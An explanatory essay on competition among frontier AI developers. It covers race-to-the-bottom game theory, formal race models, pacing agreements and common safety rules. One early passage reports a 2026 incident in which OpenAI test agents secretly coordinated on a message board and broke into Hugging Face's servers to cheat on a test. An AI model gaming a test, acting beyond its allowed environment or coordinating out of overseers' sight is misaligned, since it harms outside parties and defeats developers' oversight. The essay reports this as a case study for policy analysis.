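# Competition, safety regulation and centralisation in AI: does coordination need concentrated control?

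## The coordination problem and the different meanings of centralisation

A handful of companies train the world's most capable AI models, and they compete for customers, staff and investment. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour, securing the computers it runs on and delaying its release until the test results are good all take time. A company that does this work may fall behind rivals that don't, so it may cut the work short even if it would prefer that no company did. Writers on AI policy call this a race to the bottom on safety. Coordination is the obvious remedy and seems to require a coordinator, which raises the question of whether someone must take charge of all the companies.

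Some people who fear a race between AI companies want the companies to agree on limits among themselves. Others want one regulator with power over every company, or a single project that replaces them. Critics answer that whoever holds that much control over such a powerful technology becomes a danger too.

Frontier developers are companies or state projects that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 the leading American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed its shares in November; Google, through its DeepMind laboratory; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. An antitrust suit accuses these four of coordinating to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Meta and Microsoft belong to the wider group. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's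 chief executive, says in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* that the American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", so he considers a six-week delay to his own next model a large sacrifice.

The present dispute grew out of an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It had reduced some safeguards and was running the tests on systems it believed were sealed off from the internet. It ran tens of thousands of AI agents (copies of a model that act on their own over many steps), each of which should have worked alone. About 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets,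 in an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, none of which improved their scores. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July; OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

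OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour to its training methods and to gaps in its safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence that rivalry makes developers careless. It is better evidence that outsiders can bear the harm, since Hugging Face had no part in the test and bore much of the damage. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. The most important kind here is the hazard externality, which is the part of the catastrophe risk from one developer's speed that falls on others and that the developer therefore ignores. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that Amodei pointed to the incident in September, when he proposed that developers pace their progress together.

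### Two developers and a temptation

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each be careful or hasty. In each cell, A's payoff comes first and B's second. The numbers are arbitrary, and each covers everything the developer cares about, from revenue to its own losses in an accident.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is hasty** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being hasty, because it reaches the market first. If B is hasty, A gets 2 by being hasty but only 1 by being careful, because it falls behind and is still exposed to any harm from B's product. So A does better by being hasty in both cases. B reasons the same way, and they get 2 each when they could have had 3 each. Their relative positions are the same as if both had been careful, but both products are more dangerous.

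Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, gave the general form of this argument while all three worked at OpenAI. Care is rational for A when it has a higher expected payoff than haste. If *p* is the probability that A assigns to B being careful, the expected payoff in the example is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* for care and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* for haste. Haste is better by 1 for every value of *p*, so A would cut corners even if it were certain that B would be careful. Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma.

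A binding rule removes the temptation to be hasty by changing the payoffs. If a regulator fines haste by 2, a lone hasty developer gets 2 instead of 4 and two hasty developers get nothing, so each developer does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. A and B remain separate companies and still compete over everything else. The rule requires a regulator with real power, which has to be able to recognise haste and may set the standard in the wrong place. The regulator also has to catch offenders. If it imposes the fine of 2 only one time in three, the expected penalty is about 0.67, less than the 1 that haste gains, and both developers go back to being hasty.

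An enforceable agreement between A and B works by the same arithmetic, but they accept the penalty by contract, so no new regulator is needed. Without enforcement, the agreement would leave the numbers in the table unchanged. Even an enforceable agreement binds only those who sign it, and a third developer that stays out gains the advantage of being hasty while others are careful. Companies that meet to agree on safety standards could also agree on prices, which is one reason such meetings are suspect under antitrust law.

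A merger removes the rival. The joint owner's total payoff is 6 if both teams are careful, 5 if one is and 4 if neither is, so it chooses care without any outside pressure. But customers lose their alternative, and the owner still considers only its own losses, not the harm to the rest of the world. Askell and colleagues add that a company certain of facing no competitors would probably have weaker market incentives to develop responsibly, though it would keep some.

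So even in the hard case, solving the coordination problem requires someone who can ensure that developers lose more than they gain by rushing, but it does not require a single developer to build all the AI.

What the developers cooperate about also matters. A price war has the same structure as the situation in the table. Sellers would all gain if they all kept prices high, but each undercuts the others. Customers benefit from the lower prices, and antitrust law exists partly to stop sellers from agreeing to keep prices high. Askell and colleagues distinguish harmful competition from useful competition by its effects on outsiders. Competition that lowers prices helps the public, while competition that lowers safety can hurt both the public and the developers. They also insist that companies can stop competing on how little they spend on safety while still competing in research and products.

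### When assurance is enough

The game changes if a hasty developer facing a careful one gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoid its product, courts make it pay for the damage, or it fears its own accident. Haste is then worth 2 whatever the other developer does. Care is still worth 1 + 2*p*, which is more than 2 when *p* is above one half, so each developer will be careful if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be careful. This game is called the stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can bring down a stag only together, but each could catch a hare alone.

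In the stag hunt, both developers can still end up acting hastily, since a developer that expects the other to be hasty does best to be hasty too. But escaping this outcome can take much less than in the prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues point out that every change that solves the prisoner's dilemma would also solve the stag hunt, while some changes, such as credible information about the other developer, solve only the stag hunt. They list five factors that favour cooperation, and the example shows how each one works.

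| Factor | Change to the stag-hunt example | Confidence in the rival above which care pays |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | No payoff changes; each developer becomes surer of the other | 50% |
| Shared upside | Two careful developers get 4 each, not 3 | 33% |
| Low exposure | A careful developer with a hasty rival gets 1.5, not 1 | 33% |
| Low advantage | A hasty developer with a careful rival gets 1.5, not 2 | 40% |
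| Shared downside | Two hasty developers get 1.5 each, not 2 | 33% |

It is hard to establish which game the real developers are playing. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI complained that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that a pause in September had hurt it competitively. That sounds like a developer in a stag hunt that lacks assurance that others will cooperate. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would write the same thing if it wanted its rivals under the same limits, and a company's account of its own motives should be treated with some caution.

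The closeness of the race suggests that companies are in the game where cooperation is harder. Askell and colleagues expect front-runners to gain more from abandoning cooperation when they are nearly equal, as they would be with the gap of a "few months" that Amodei describes. Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can reward care and punish haste, which makes cooperation easier than in a single round. But very fast progress leaves fewer rounds, and if one advance could settle the contest, there may be no later round in which to retaliate.

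The whole analysis also assumes that companies benefit from being first. Askell and colleagues concede that this may be wrong, since late entrants often do better by learning from the leader's mistakes. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they generally do not race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues argue that this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive in that industry.

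This account leaves out two facts that matter for what follows. First, care comes in degrees, so a company may honestly believe it is keeping a bargain that its rival thinks it has broken. Second, a company can be hasty unintentionally, because it fails to foresee the consequences of weak safeguards. The Hugging Face incident looks more like this kind of failure than a calculated gamble. Formal race models relax other assumptions, especially about the number of developers and what each knows about the others.

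### Building, rule-making and checking

"Centralisation" can refer to three different activities, and much of the argument about it comes from people who have different ones in mind.

The first is building the models. Centralisation of development means that fewer independent projects build frontier models, with one project as the limit. This count ignores differences in project size, which measures of market concentration include. The merger of A and B is centralisation in this sense.

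Centralisation of rules means that one authority sets binding requirements for all developers, who remain separate and keep competing. It does not depend on the number of developers. A country could have twenty developers and one rule-maker, or a single developer that no authority regulates.

The third task is checking compliance, which determines whether violators are ever penalised. It can be separated from the other two. In American nuclear power, the industry can carry out its own inspections because an outside body can impose penalties. Plant operators run the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Observers generally rate it as more successful than Responsible Care, a comparable programme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest that one reason is the institute's agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the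 programme and impose sanctions.

OpenAI's handling of the July incident is an example of checking without that backing. The company asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), who summarised the findings for Redwood, also said that OpenAI had defined this period. By OpenAI's own timeline, the agents had first used the message board in May and kept attacking the company's internal network until 19 July. The 91-page analysis gave the public far more information than it would otherwise have had, but it covered only the week that OpenAI had chosen.

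Someone who rejects a single national project because it gives its leaders too much power may therefore not object to a single rule-maker, and someone who distrusts a single rule-maker may still welcome common inspections. The risks also differ, because a monopoly builder controls the technology itself, while a rule-maker can decide who may build models without owning any.

### From independent rivals to a single project

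The main arrangements differ in who performs each activity.

| Arrangement | Who builds | Who sets the limits | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rivals | Several developers | Each developer for itself, within general law | The developer, and outsiders it invites |
| Pacing agreement | Several developers | The developers that sign | The signatories, or a body they appoint |
| Common rule | Several developers | A public authority | The authority, or auditors it recognises |
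| Single project | One organisation | The project, or the government behind it | Whoever has power over the project |

Independent rivals can still influence one another for the better. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of it, and those companies become interested in the practice. In the terms of the example, a company earns a bonus for taking care. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he admits a tension, since Anthropic's example has the most influence when Anthropic leads, but its lead speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that a company that races in order to set an example encourages others to race as well as to follow the example,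 which is not worthwhile if the example falls short of what safety requires. Amodei now wants legislation too, so he evidently does not expect the bonus to be enough.

Rivals can also cooperate in part. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists forms of cooperation ranging from testing one another's models and sharing accident reports, to pooling computing power for safety work, to agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Only the pause is a pacing agreement, meaning an agreement among rival developers to directly limit how fast they advance or release capabilities. It is also the form most exposed to antitrust law.

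A common rule is a limit or duty that binds every developer, so that none falls behind competitors by complying. Amodei's November proposals are common rules, and include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. He argues in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." At the end of November the United States had no such federal law. Tam's *United States* describes a voluntary accord at the White House, several bills in Congress and a set of differing state laws. Illinois, for instance, will require annual independent audits from 2028, which combines one rule-maker with outside auditors.

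The most centralised arrangement is a single project, in which only one organisation, national or international, may develop the most capable AI within its territory or alliance. Developers could in principle create such a project without a government. In 2018 OpenAI pledged that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing and start assisting that project. Under the pledge, two close rivals would become something like A and B after their merger, just when they would be most tempted to rush, but somebody would have to judge which project was close enough and careful enough to deserve the help. OpenAI had a different emphasis in its statement of November 2026, crediting competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power and asking for common standards among many successful companies, with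 no sole winner.

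## How the number of developers changes speed and risk

The example of A and B has only two companies, so it cannot show whether ten developers are more dangerous than three, or whether mergers would help. Economists and philosophers have built models that can, and in most of them more developers means faster development and a higher chance of catastrophe. But several contain cases in which an extra developer makes no difference or even lowers the risk, and the size of the effect depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

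### Cutting precautions to win

Much of the later work builds on a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels do not directly affect the risk of disaster, because the losers build nothing.

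A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. Here *e* is the team's enmity towards the rival. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause (2021)* points out that giving every team 0 after a disaster assumes that a disaster hurts every firm equally.

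The maximum capability, *µ*, determines how much skill matters. Dropping all precautions adds at most one point to a team's score. If capabilities range over five points, recklessness rarely changes which team wins, but if they range over half a point, a reckless team can easily beat a more capable one.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, since research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All the teams choose the same *s*, and one of them considers lowering it by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*.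 The gain and the cost are equal when

*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

with complete safety if this comes to more than 1. At that level no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If *µ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. A team with more rivals is less likely to win in any case, so its own caution is less likely to matter, while cutting corners helps its chances as much as before.

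If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risk than stronger teams, which have less need to.

If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team wins, and its safety level *s* depends on its lead over the second team, *Δ*. The second team could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking would be worth about *s* − *Δ* to the second team, and letting the leader win would be worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between teams. These are equal at *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses that safety level, the highest at which the second team gains nothing by overtaking. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.4, so a narrow lead is dangerous even though the same team always wins.

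The formulas give the following risks of disaster when enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 5 | Five teams, *µ* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Increasing the number of teams from two to five usually raises the risk, sometimes by a lot. It makes no difference when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and skill matters so much that all five take complete precautions. It lowers the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of five. Armstrong and colleagues consider this last case too special to base policy on, and recommend encouraging teams to merge.

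The table also contains the paper's oddest result, that risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Public knowledge is somewhat safer than private knowledge at *µ* = 1, but several times more dangerous at *µ* = 5, because close second teams are common and fields made up entirely of weak teams are rare.

This model does not include time. Each team chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to what the others do, and no team earns anything before the race ends. The model can therefore show how much safety the winner gives up, but not how many months racing saves.

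In *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), by contrast, which models a contest for a prize, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and each further competitor makes the players less reckless. The players all end up equally active even if they value the prize differently, and only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. A year later, Polborn and two co-authors presented a model in which more firms means more risk. The effect of an extra competitor evidently depends a good deal on how the modeller sets up the race.

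### More firms sharing the same resources

That later model is from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work. In the model, firms divide scarce resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, but leaves less for making it safe.

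If the industry's total resources are fixed, each firm has less when there are more firms. Each then devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk of doom when it arrives is higher. Assuming fixed resources is right for a merger in which the combined firm keeps all its predecessors' computers. It is less suited to a newcomer that builds its own data centres, because that adds to the industry's total.

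Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they race even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

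An example with invented numbers shows why two firms might race even when both expect to lose by it. Suppose AGI has a 60% chance of going well, in which case the winner gains 10, and a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe in which every firm loses 30. The winner's expected payoff is 6 − 12 = −6. A firm that stays out while its rival wins expects −12. If it races with an even chance of winning, it expects 3 − 12 = −9, which is better than −12, so neither firm drops out alone. Both would get 0 if neither raced, so both would welcome a rule that stopped them together. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may be why some executives invest billions in AI while asking governments to regulate it.

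More resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. Limiting computing power lowers the risk when there are more firms than this, but can raise it when there are fewer, because each firm may spend part of any extra computing power on safety. A regulator would therefore have to know how firms value the prize and how dangerous AGI is to decide whether to restrict computing power or subsidise it. Dziuda favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

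A firm that credibly commits to slower, safer development also lowers the risk in this model, because its competitors slow down too. A government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed may do the same, by offering a safer route to AGI and making private firms more cautious. Such a project adds a developer, so the kind of developer that enters can matter more than the number of developers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that each of these policies can improve welfare in some environments.

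### What a month of delay is worth

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the effect of competition. The paper models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power, which it chooses, to capability research, another 5% to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. When the share for capability research is 50%, the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

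Some of the risk comes from having a capable model in use, and it grows with each month of use. The rest comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows, and it grows with each gain in capability. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks. Slower development therefore means more months of exposure, but also more safety knowledge at every level of capability.

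Gan adds up the danger over the whole period as a cumulative hazard, *H*. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), so a probability of 75% corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39. He defines the value of a month, *V*, as the amount by which one more month of delay reduces *H*, so a value of 8.3% means a reduction of 0.083. In his baseline, *V* is higher when the labs are moving faster, so the first months of delay reduce *H* the most.

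A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake. Otherwise, each lab has a business worth *B*, and one also wins a prize *Π* for commercial leadership. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by *e*^*κ*. Gan uses *κ* = 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

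How much danger must a month of delay remove before a lab will accept it? Take *N* identical labs and let one of them consider finishing slightly earlier. For each month it saves:

- The lab receives its payoff sooner, which is worth the monthly discount rate *r*.
- Its chance of winning, 1/*N*, rises at the rate *κ*(*N* − 1)/*N*². Multiplied by the prize and divided by the lab's expected stake of *B* + *Π*/*N*, this is a proportional gain of *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *π* = *Π*/(*Π* + *NB*) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.
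- The industry's hazard rises by only *V*/*N*, because each lab accounts for one *N*th of it.

The lab stops speeding up when the added hazard equals the two gains, so *V*/*N* = *r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*. Multiplying by *N* gives the hurdle that a month of delay has to clear:

*V* = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

If a common rule sets one research share for every lab, they all finish together. Speed then no longer affects who wins the prize, and the whole hazard counts, so the hurdle is just *r*. The hurdle for racing labs is higher by (*N* − 1)*r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. The first term comes from the hazard externality. The second comes from the contest, in which any improvement in one lab's odds lowers its rivals' odds and the industry gains nothing.

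Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month and the prize at three times *B*. The hurdles and their consequences are then as follows.

| Arrangement | *π* | *Nr* | *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff period | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 3/5 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 3/6 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
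| Four racing labs | 3/7 | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, common rule | 3/6 | n/a | n/a | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Merging two of the three labs would reduce the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while a common rule would reduce it by 69 points and leave all three in business. But the rule allows almost no capability research, and the labs finish within six years only because their computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the best share for capability research would be 7.7%, with a takeoff period of 30 months and a catastrophe probability of 47%, which is still lower than after the merger.

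One lab that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule would. If it adopts the rule's research share, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The catastrophe probability falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement that the rule would bring. When the labs are nearly level, a slight slowdown by one makes the others slow down if *Π*/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. Gan's baseline lies exactly on the boundary. These results are much less encouraging than the finding of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that competitors follow a credible commitment, and the difference probably matters for any company that hopes to lead by example.

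Requiring more safety research without limiting speed also leaves a high risk of catastrophe. If every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs put all the rest into capability research and none into serving customers. The probability of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if a common rule also limits speed. Gan therefore expects that September's White House accord, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, will not slow the race.

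### How far to trust these numbers

Gan describes his figures as an illustrative scenario. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are its members' judgments. Nobody has measured *κ* either. Gan assumed that three racing labs would choose a research share of 50% and solved for the *κ* that makes them do so. The 8.3% hurdle for three labs follows from that assumption, so it cannot count as evidence for it.

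The same goes for much of Gan's claim that the contest drives the race. Discounting and the hazard externality account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 percentage points, so the contest must account for the rest. In his comparison of catastrophe probabilities, removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%. The order matters because the contest and the externality strengthen each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives three times as much weight, relative to that danger, to everything it gains from speed, including the prize.

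The effect is smaller if the estimated danger is lower. If racing carries a catastrophe probability of 25%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest then accounts for 44% of the gap, down from 65%. Below about 11.8%, no value of *κ* makes the labs choose a research share of 50%, because discounting and the hazard externality already push them past it. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10%. Those surveys asked a broader question than his model does, but his numbers are unsuitable for a reader who shares that view.

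The method also fails if takeoff at full speed takes less than about 13 months, and the median forecasts Gan cites range from 9 to 18 months. If he keeps *κ* at 0.075 in these shorter cases, the labs race at the maximum research share of 95%.

Gan's baseline also holds the industry's hazard constant at any given research share, however many labs there are, so each of four labs carries a quarter of the danger. This isolates the effect of competition, but it seems more natural to suppose that a fourth lab training dangerous models adds danger of its own. He also tries a version in which each lab carries a fixed hazard, equal to a third of the three-lab total. The hurdle then becomes 3*r* + 3*κ*(1 − 1/*N*)*π*, which is 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three labs, each may do less capability research as others join. The total danger still rises in all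 the cases he calculates, from one lab to five, because more labs are producing it, though he calls this a numerical result and not a theorem.

The model also leaves out the revenue that labs earn along the way, the benefits to their customers and the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else. The common rule in the table is the pace that would suit the labs best as a group, and the public might want a different pace.

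### If every lab published its findings

Gan finds that the contest between labs disappears if every lab publishes its capability findings completely and immediately. All of them then work from one shared frontier, so no lab can get ahead.

A shared frontier also removes the hazard externality. With separate frontiers, a lab that does more research gets the full benefit of finishing earlier but counts only one *N*th of the danger. With a shared frontier, one lab's extra research brings the common finishing date forward by only one *N*th as much as the same increase by every lab would, and it raises the common hazard in the same proportion. The lab therefore weighs the benefit and the danger on equal terms, and its hurdle falls to *r*, as under a common rule. In the three-lab baseline, the average research share falls to 0.06%, compared with 0.33% if the contest were removed but the frontiers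 stayed separate.

This is not a forecast of what happens when companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A company that releases its findings after a delay keeps a head start for that long, and one that does some research in private has a reason to speed that research up. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read the findings too. He interprets catastrophe as AI that escapes its developers' control, so his calculation does not include the danger that a terrorist uses published findings to build a weapon.

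### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else

A company can also take risks with a model it has already built. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (*AI Safety and Competition*, 2026) studied two firms that each have an AI system that may be unsafe. A firm can release its system at once, or test it privately and decide later. Private tests give imperfect information, while a release reveals whether the system is safe. An unsafe system harms society, and the firm pays for part of the harm before withdrawing the system. A firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market than one that follows. The two systems resemble each other, so if one is unsafe, the other probably is too.

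Choi and colleagues compare the firms' choices with those of a merged owner, who would maximise their joint profit. They assume that an immediate release loses money on average, before counting any later benefits. If private tests are perfect, the firms learn nothing from an early release, so a merged owner would wait. Two rivals may both release immediately, because each wants the head start. Similar technology makes this worse, because a head start is valuable against a rival whose product also turns out to be safe, and the more alike the systems are, the more often both are safe.

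But rivalry can also make firms too slow. When private tests are poor and the systems are very similar, one firm's release is an excellent test of the other's product. If the firms merged, their owner might want to release both systems at once to learn from the experience. Separate firms may each wait for the other to go first, so that only one system comes out, or neither does. As the probability of an unsafe system rises, competition first leads to premature release, then to too little release. When the probability is high enough, nobody releases early with or without competition, so rivalry does harm only at lower levels of risk.

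In some cases there is more than one equilibrium, and each firm rushes only because it fears that the other will. Assuring each firm that the other won't rush could then be enough to stop them, as in the stag hunt.

Even here, a merger would not guarantee that the timing of a release is best for society. A monopolist's timing matches society's only when the ratio of the harm it does not pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of its customers' benefit to its own profit. If the law made the firm pay for a quarter of the harm, for example, its customers would have to gain three times as much as the firm. Choi and colleagues would therefore start with liability, then reduce first-mover advantages and the similarity of the firms' technology. Where governments cannot do this, they see a case for regulating releases directly. Their analysis covers at most two firms, so it compares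 competition with joint control but does not show whether five rivals are worse than two.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Labs often have internal models that are more capable than anything they sell. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows why this matters for voluntary restraint. The paper's economic model also has two firms, but each can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research or society's preparations, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's, where *α* is larger than *β*.

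The firms can advance exactly as fast as the threshold, which is safe but slow. Whether they do depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to race from the threshold.

- If it is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), a firm that races forever does better than it would under permanent pacing, whatever its rival does, so pacing cannot last.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, a leading firm would rather slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium of the main model, while pacing is.
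- Between these values, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, which favours pacing. More patient firms and greater danger also favour pacing. But a race would still be possible even if safety research advanced almost as fast as the firms could.

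In the middle range, the threat of a permanent race can sustain the agreement. Both firms pace until one races, and then both race forever. The threat works only if each firm can see its rival's progress. Suppose each firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them, after a delay *L*. A firm that cheats can then race for that long while its rival still paces, so it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* by the time the rival notices.

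With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 whenever capability exceeds the threshold, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. Cheating is worth 0.34 if the rival notices immediately, so neither firm cheats. It is worth 0.40 if the rival takes about 0.61 units of time to notice, and nearly 0.42 if the delay is very long, so pacing collapses once the delay exceeds about 0.61. The units are arbitrary, but there is always some such limit unless racing is dangerous enough to deter the firms by itself. In that case pacing survives any delay, although mutual racing is also an equilibrium whenever there is a delay.

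In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowing rivals' capabilities increases risk because teams choose only once, so a team that knows a rival is close can gamble without fear of retaliation. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep responding to each other, so information lets them catch a cheat. Real labs release AI models several times a year and react to one another's releases, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide to an agreement, though Armstrong and colleagues' model better fits a final sprint.

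Fudenberg and Koh's model has at most two firms, so nobody can join the race from outside, and its safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms spend on safety. An agreement among real labs would have to deal with both new entrants and the effect of safety spending on that threshold.

### Fewer developers or one rule

Someone who cared only about the probability of catastrophe could use these models to argue for mergers, but partial mergers reduce that probability only a little in the one model that quantifies them. In Gan's baseline, two labs still race, and catastrophe is still more likely than not. To match the common rule, mergers would have to continue until one lab remained. With *N* = 1, his formula gives a hurdle of *r*, the same as for three labs under the rule.

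In these models, a single lab looks as good as a common rule because none of them counts the harm a winner might do to everyone else with a technology that nobody can match. In Gan's model, some lab always wins the prize, and a lab's payoff depends only on survival, the date of arrival and the value of the business. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it matters who wins, but only because of the teams' enmity towards each other.

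The models' assumptions also favour the common rule. Gan assumes that every lab obeys it, although he notes that a lab could still improve its odds of winning the prize by secretly speeding up. The models leave out the cost of an authority that could prevent this and the chance that the authority sets the wrong pace.

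## Evidence on whether competition weakens safety

Race models assume that developers with rivals give up some safety to gain speed. Nobody can test this directly, because there is no AI industry without competition to compare with. The evidence comes from experiments in which people play simplified races for money, from the developers' own policies and conduct, and from older industries where researchers could measure safety as competition or profits changed.

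### A laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development, then saw each other's choice and progress. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. From the end of the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

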